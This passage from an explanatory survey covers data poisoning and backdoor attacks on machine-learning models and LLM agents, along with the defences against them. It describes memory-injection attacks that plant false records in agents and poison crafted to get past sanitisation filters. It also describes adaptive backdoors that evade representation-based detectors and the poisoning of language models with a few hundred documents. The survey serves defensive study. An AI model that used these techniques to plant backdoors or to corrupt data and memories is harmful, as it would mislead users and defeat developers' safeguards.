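In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), an ordinary user sent requests to an agent to plant false records that misled it when it later served other people. More than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the full attack worked more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites these figures but notes that they come largely from idealised conditions. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would need the victim's login. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises this objection against several earlier attacks. An attacker who uses poisoned web pages or messages does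 not need the login.

Many agents save only what seems important, which offers some protection. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such systems often discard simple malicious notes or split them into separate entries, and it presents an attack designed to survive this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in text that a model reads) only partly cover attacks on memory.

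### What counts as poisoning

Writers have long used the word "poisoning" loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) covers spammers who add innocent words to get a message past a filter, which is evasion. It also covers spammers who add words so that, once a user reports the message, the filter will block legitimate mail, which is poisoning in the strict sense. Zou and colleagues put "poisoned" in the name of their attack but state that it does not poison any model's training data.

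Attacks on test-time adaptation meet even the strict definition, because the inputs become training data. Corrupted benchmarks and votes count only if the term includes evaluation data. Attacks on document collections and memories alter the system's answers to later users but not the language model's parameters, so they count only if the definition doesn't require the parameters to change. Where the change occurs affects how the developer can repair the damage.

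| Attack | What it changes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels or rigged votes | Scores and rankings | Correct the data and recalculate |
| Evasion | The answer to one input | None needed, but the weakness remains |
| Poisoned adaptation | The model's parameters | Restore an earlier copy |
| Poisoned documents or memories | The text that the model reads | Delete the text |

An agent's memories can be harder to clean up than documents, because the agent may have merged a poisoned note with accurate ones or acted on it and saved the results.

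## Defences and how far they hold, 2017 to 2026

In its 2008 test, the RONI filter caught every email in the dictionary attack and none in the focused attack. Many later defences have had similarly mixed results. Each relied on an assumption about what poisoned data looks like and worked against existing attacks, but researchers then designed an attack to break that assumption.

Li and colleagues distinguish defences that remove suspicious examples before training, those that limit the examples' effect during training, and those that look for damage in the finished model or try to repair it.

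### Removing outliers

Sanitisation is usually based on the assumption that an example has to be unusual to do much harm. In the line-fitting example, discarding distant points would have forced the attacker to supply most of the data.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attacker could do after a filter had removed outliers from the training data. The filter discarded examples that lay too far from the centre of their class, either in overall distance or along the line between the two class centres.

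Suppose the attacker adds p poisoned examples for every clean one. For any model θ, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data can be no higher than

C(θ) + p·W(θ)

C(θ) is the average loss of model θ on the clean data, and W(θ) is its highest loss on any example the filter would accept. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot exceed θ's. If some model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any acceptable example, then 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones cannot push the loss above 0.08.

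The bound is approximate. It assumes that the filter removes little important clean data and that a classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data. It also requires that training find the best possible classifier, which may not happen with neural networks.

The table shows error rates for two image tasks with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

| Task | No poison | Ideal filter, attacks tried | Ideal filter, upper bound | Realistic filter, attacked |
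|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | At most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | At most 4% | 10% | 22% |

The ideal filter knew the true centre of each class, but a real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. If all the poison for a class sits at one point, it pulls the centre towards it, and a filter with radius r will accept it up to a distance of (1 + p)r from the true centre. The centre moves by at most pr, the same limit that Kloft and Laskov found for anomaly detectors. Moving the centres also rotates the line between them, and this rotation did more to defeat the filter. Both tasks remained safe with up to five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

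Text was harder to protect. Three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 23%, even with the ideal filter. The classifier used 89,527 words as features, many of them irrelevant, so an attacker could change a review in many ways without moving it far from the centre.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters that each discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class. The older attacks they tried all failed, so they designed three new ones that took the filters into account.

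One filter discarded examples that were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can defeat it by adding six copies of the same example, so that each has five close neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that poison for a two-class SVM can be just as effective when it consists of copies of only two examples.

Another filter discards examples that the trained model fits badly. To get past it, the attacker picks a bad model that the developer could plausibly end up with, then searches for poison that this model fits well. If the attack produces that model, the poison fits too well for the filter to discard it.

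With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the best attack raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. One version took 27 seconds to find poisoned examples that raised the spam filter's error rate to 17%, while an attack based on gradient ascent took nearly five hours. The digit classifier was hardly affected, as expected from the earlier bounds.

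The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. The filters were also fully automatic, whereas a person might have noticed that the poisoned emails made no sense. The filter based on poor fit worked better when the developer used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected.

Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more harmful when the developer filtered by distance, because a more rigid model cannot fit a few poisoned examples separately from the rest. Demontis and colleagues had found, however, that regularisation tends to weaken transferred poison. Because its effect varies, developers cannot count on regularisation as a defence.

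These attacks targeted linear classifiers. According to Lu's *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025), neural networks are much more resistant to attacks that lower general accuracy. But adapting a pretrained network to very different data, such as medical data, can make it more vulnerable.

### Looking inside the network

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for signs of backdoors in a network's internal representations. Because the trigger is a strong clue to the label, they expected the network to amplify it.

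The developer first trains a network on all the data. For each class, they calculate the average representation R̄ and find the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each example x, with representation R(x), then gets the score

((R(x) − R̄)·v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works when the poisoned images form a separate group. If they make up a share s of the class and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, they add s(1 − s)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if Δ² is at least 6σ²/s, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. This condition requires a gap of about 8 standard deviations when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24 when 1% is. Smaller gaps can suffice,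 but sparse poison is harder to find because it adds less variance for the same gap.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after cleaning, and the backdoor stopped working. With 250, cleaning left 57 in the worst case, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

The method always removes some clean data. It discards 1.5 times as many images from each class as the developer thinks an attacker might have added. To guard against 250 poisoned images, it would remove 375 from each of the ten classes, even though the poisoned images are probably all in one class.

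Spectral signatures did badly against hidden-trigger backdoors, whose poisoned images hardly form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave the defence the identity of the poisoned class and let it flag 135 of 800 images. The defence found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests and about half in the best one.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made ordinary backdoors harder to find. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but leaves their labels correct, so the network can no longer rely on the trigger alone and represents the poisoned images more like clean ones. The attacker also uses weak, varied triggers in training and a stronger one in the attack itself.

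The next table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after four defences had cleaned the data. All four look for separate groups in the network's representations. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, and the two adaptive attacks also used 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with triggers.

| Defence | Ordinary patch | Adaptive blended pattern | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
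| Spectral signatures | 1.3% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 1.1% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 1.0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks worked with 150 poisoned images but became easier to detect with many more, such as 1,000. An attacker therefore has to limit the amount of poison. Researchers have continued to refine the spectral signature method for other kinds of data, such as code (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, 2025).

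### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that does not need to recognise poison. It assigns each training example to one of k parts using a hash of that example alone, so adding one example cannot move any others. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

An added example can affect only one model and so change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a file is malicious. Even if an attacker adds 54 examples and each one changes a vote, the result is still 126 to 124. One more could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is safe against

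⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data. The table shows how many changes the method could withstand for at least half of the test images. The last column is for a variant that assumes the attacker can change only labels.

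| Dataset | Added or removed images | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |

These guarantees come with lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The CIFAR-10 result in the middle column came from 50 models trained on about 1,000 images each. Together they classified about 70% of clean images correctly, while the single networks that Tran and colleagues trained were right on more than 92%.

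Computing time need not be a serious obstacle to aggregation defences. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained narrower networks on separate parts of a dataset of 1.28 million small photos. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

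The amount of data is a harder limit. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating a rough maximum for the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can tolerate many more poisoned examples than this ratio. If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence when the models learn efficiently, and the main way to improve it is to find models that need less data.

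This defence is far from practical against some of the attacks described earlier. To guarantee an answer against the 6,000 poisoned examples that Severi and colleagues added to EMBER, 12,000 models would have to agree, each trained on about 50 programs. For the 250 documents that poisoned language models, about 500 models would have to agree. If they split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in that experiment, each would learn from only about half a billion.

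Voting is more promising against attacks that need few examples. Yang, Wang and colleagues often got a file misclassified by adding 25 mislabelled copies of it. If an attacker had only one target, a vote of 76 to 24 among 100 models would guarantee the right answer against 25 added files. Each model would train on about 2,400 files from that study's data.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. It does this by making sure that no single example has much effect on the result, which also limits poisoning. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models,

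P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M(D) is the model produced by training on D, a process that is partly random. Smaller ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise.

Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a 0.1% chance of accepting a certain malicious file. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. Each further example multiplies the limit by about 2.7, so five could raise the chance to 15%, and with seven the limit exceeds 100% and the guarantee gives no protection. For the guarantee to limit the effect of 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be below 0.028.

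An attack may still fail once the guarantee runs out, because the formula describes the worst case. Unlike voting, differential privacy needs only one model and covers any behaviour, including the text a language model writes. But the noise lowers accuracy, and a smaller ε requires more noise. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions both the loss of accuracy and the weakening of the guarantee as the number of poisoned examples grows. It describes protection against targeted poisoning as an extra benefit for developers who need differential privacy for other reasons.

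### Repairing a trained model

A developer who has found all the poison can delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This can be too expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether machine unlearning could replace retraining. They tried several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, against both targeted attacks and attacks that lowered general accuracy. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget.

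This can be difficult. In the line-fitting example, for instance, an unlearning method that relied on an influence function would leave most of the distant point's damage in place.

Other methods, which do not require the developer to find the poison, use a small clean dataset to look for a trigger or train the model further. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data weakened backdoors at very different speeds, so a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell when to stop.

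### Learning from confirmed poison

*SAGE*, from October 2026, describes a method for developers who have already found some of the poisoned data. Many defences compare the training data with examples verified as clean, but they can fail even if less than 1% of those examples are poisoned. Checking the examples by hand is unreliable, since 48 professional annotators in an earlier study cited in the paper missed more than 86% of correctly labelled poisoned images.

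SAGE uses verified examples of both kinds. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, it had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a different image collection measures how similar every other training image is to these 22. The suspicion score for image i is

Σ gⱼ·exp(τ·simᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(τ·simᵢⱼ)

where simᵢⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for clean images, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, an image has to resemble the poison considerably more. If τ is 13 and the image is equally similar to all the clean examples, the difference in similarity must be at least 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

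The table compares SAGE with three other defences against a gradient matching attack that uses 500 poisoned images and changes pixel values by up to 16. The figures are averages over 20 trials.

| Defence | Poison found | Total images removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
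| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found by far the most poisoned images and removed relatively few clean ones. But the attack success rate also fell to 10% with Deep k-NN, which left more than 450 poisoned images in the data. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points with both defences, although each removed less than 2% of the images. Differences in training may therefore account for part of these results, which the researchers do not explain.

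SAGE was less successful against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. It wrongly removed about 200 clean images when its clean examples came from every class, but 1,500 or more when they were chosen at random.

The method assumes that the remaining poison resembles the poison already found. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this might make each one less effective. The researchers describe this attack but did not test it. They also did not test what happens if someone mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

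Security companies may be well placed to use a method like SAGE, because their analysts sometimes find crafted files while investigating an incident. But SAGE has been tested only on ordinary pictures and would need a different measure of similarity for programs.

### Controlling data at its source

The US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They advise developers to use reliable sources, record where data comes from, check files with cryptographic hashes, authenticate changes with digital signatures, control access and keep assessing risks. NIST also recommends protecting the integrity of training data and warns that targeted poisoning is especially hard to defend against.

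The advice is sensible, but neither document includes measurements of how much each step reduces poisoning. The estimates for web datasets described earlier cover hashes and waiting periods, but Bursztein gave no measurements for limits on contributors, and the agencies gave none for provenance records.

Provenance records are mainly useful after someone discovers an attack, when a developer can use them to find everything else from the same source. Without them, the developer has to search the whole dataset for similar examples. The records do not show that data is free of poison, since a trusted source can also supply poisoned data.

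Limits on how much each contributor can add work best against attacks that need a lot of data. If each account could add only ten files, an attacker who needed 6,000 poisoned files would have to control 600 accounts, but one who needed 25 mislabelled copies of one program would have to control only three.

Labels from independent sources can help against these smaller attacks. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent sources, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1%. If two of the sources copy the third, as some antivirus engines do, the chance is still 10%.

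In malware detection, where delay is harmful, a company could block exact copies of a new malicious file immediately but keep the file out of its classifier's training data for a few weeks. This would give antivirus engines time to correct their verdicts, but the classifier would take longer to recognise new variants.
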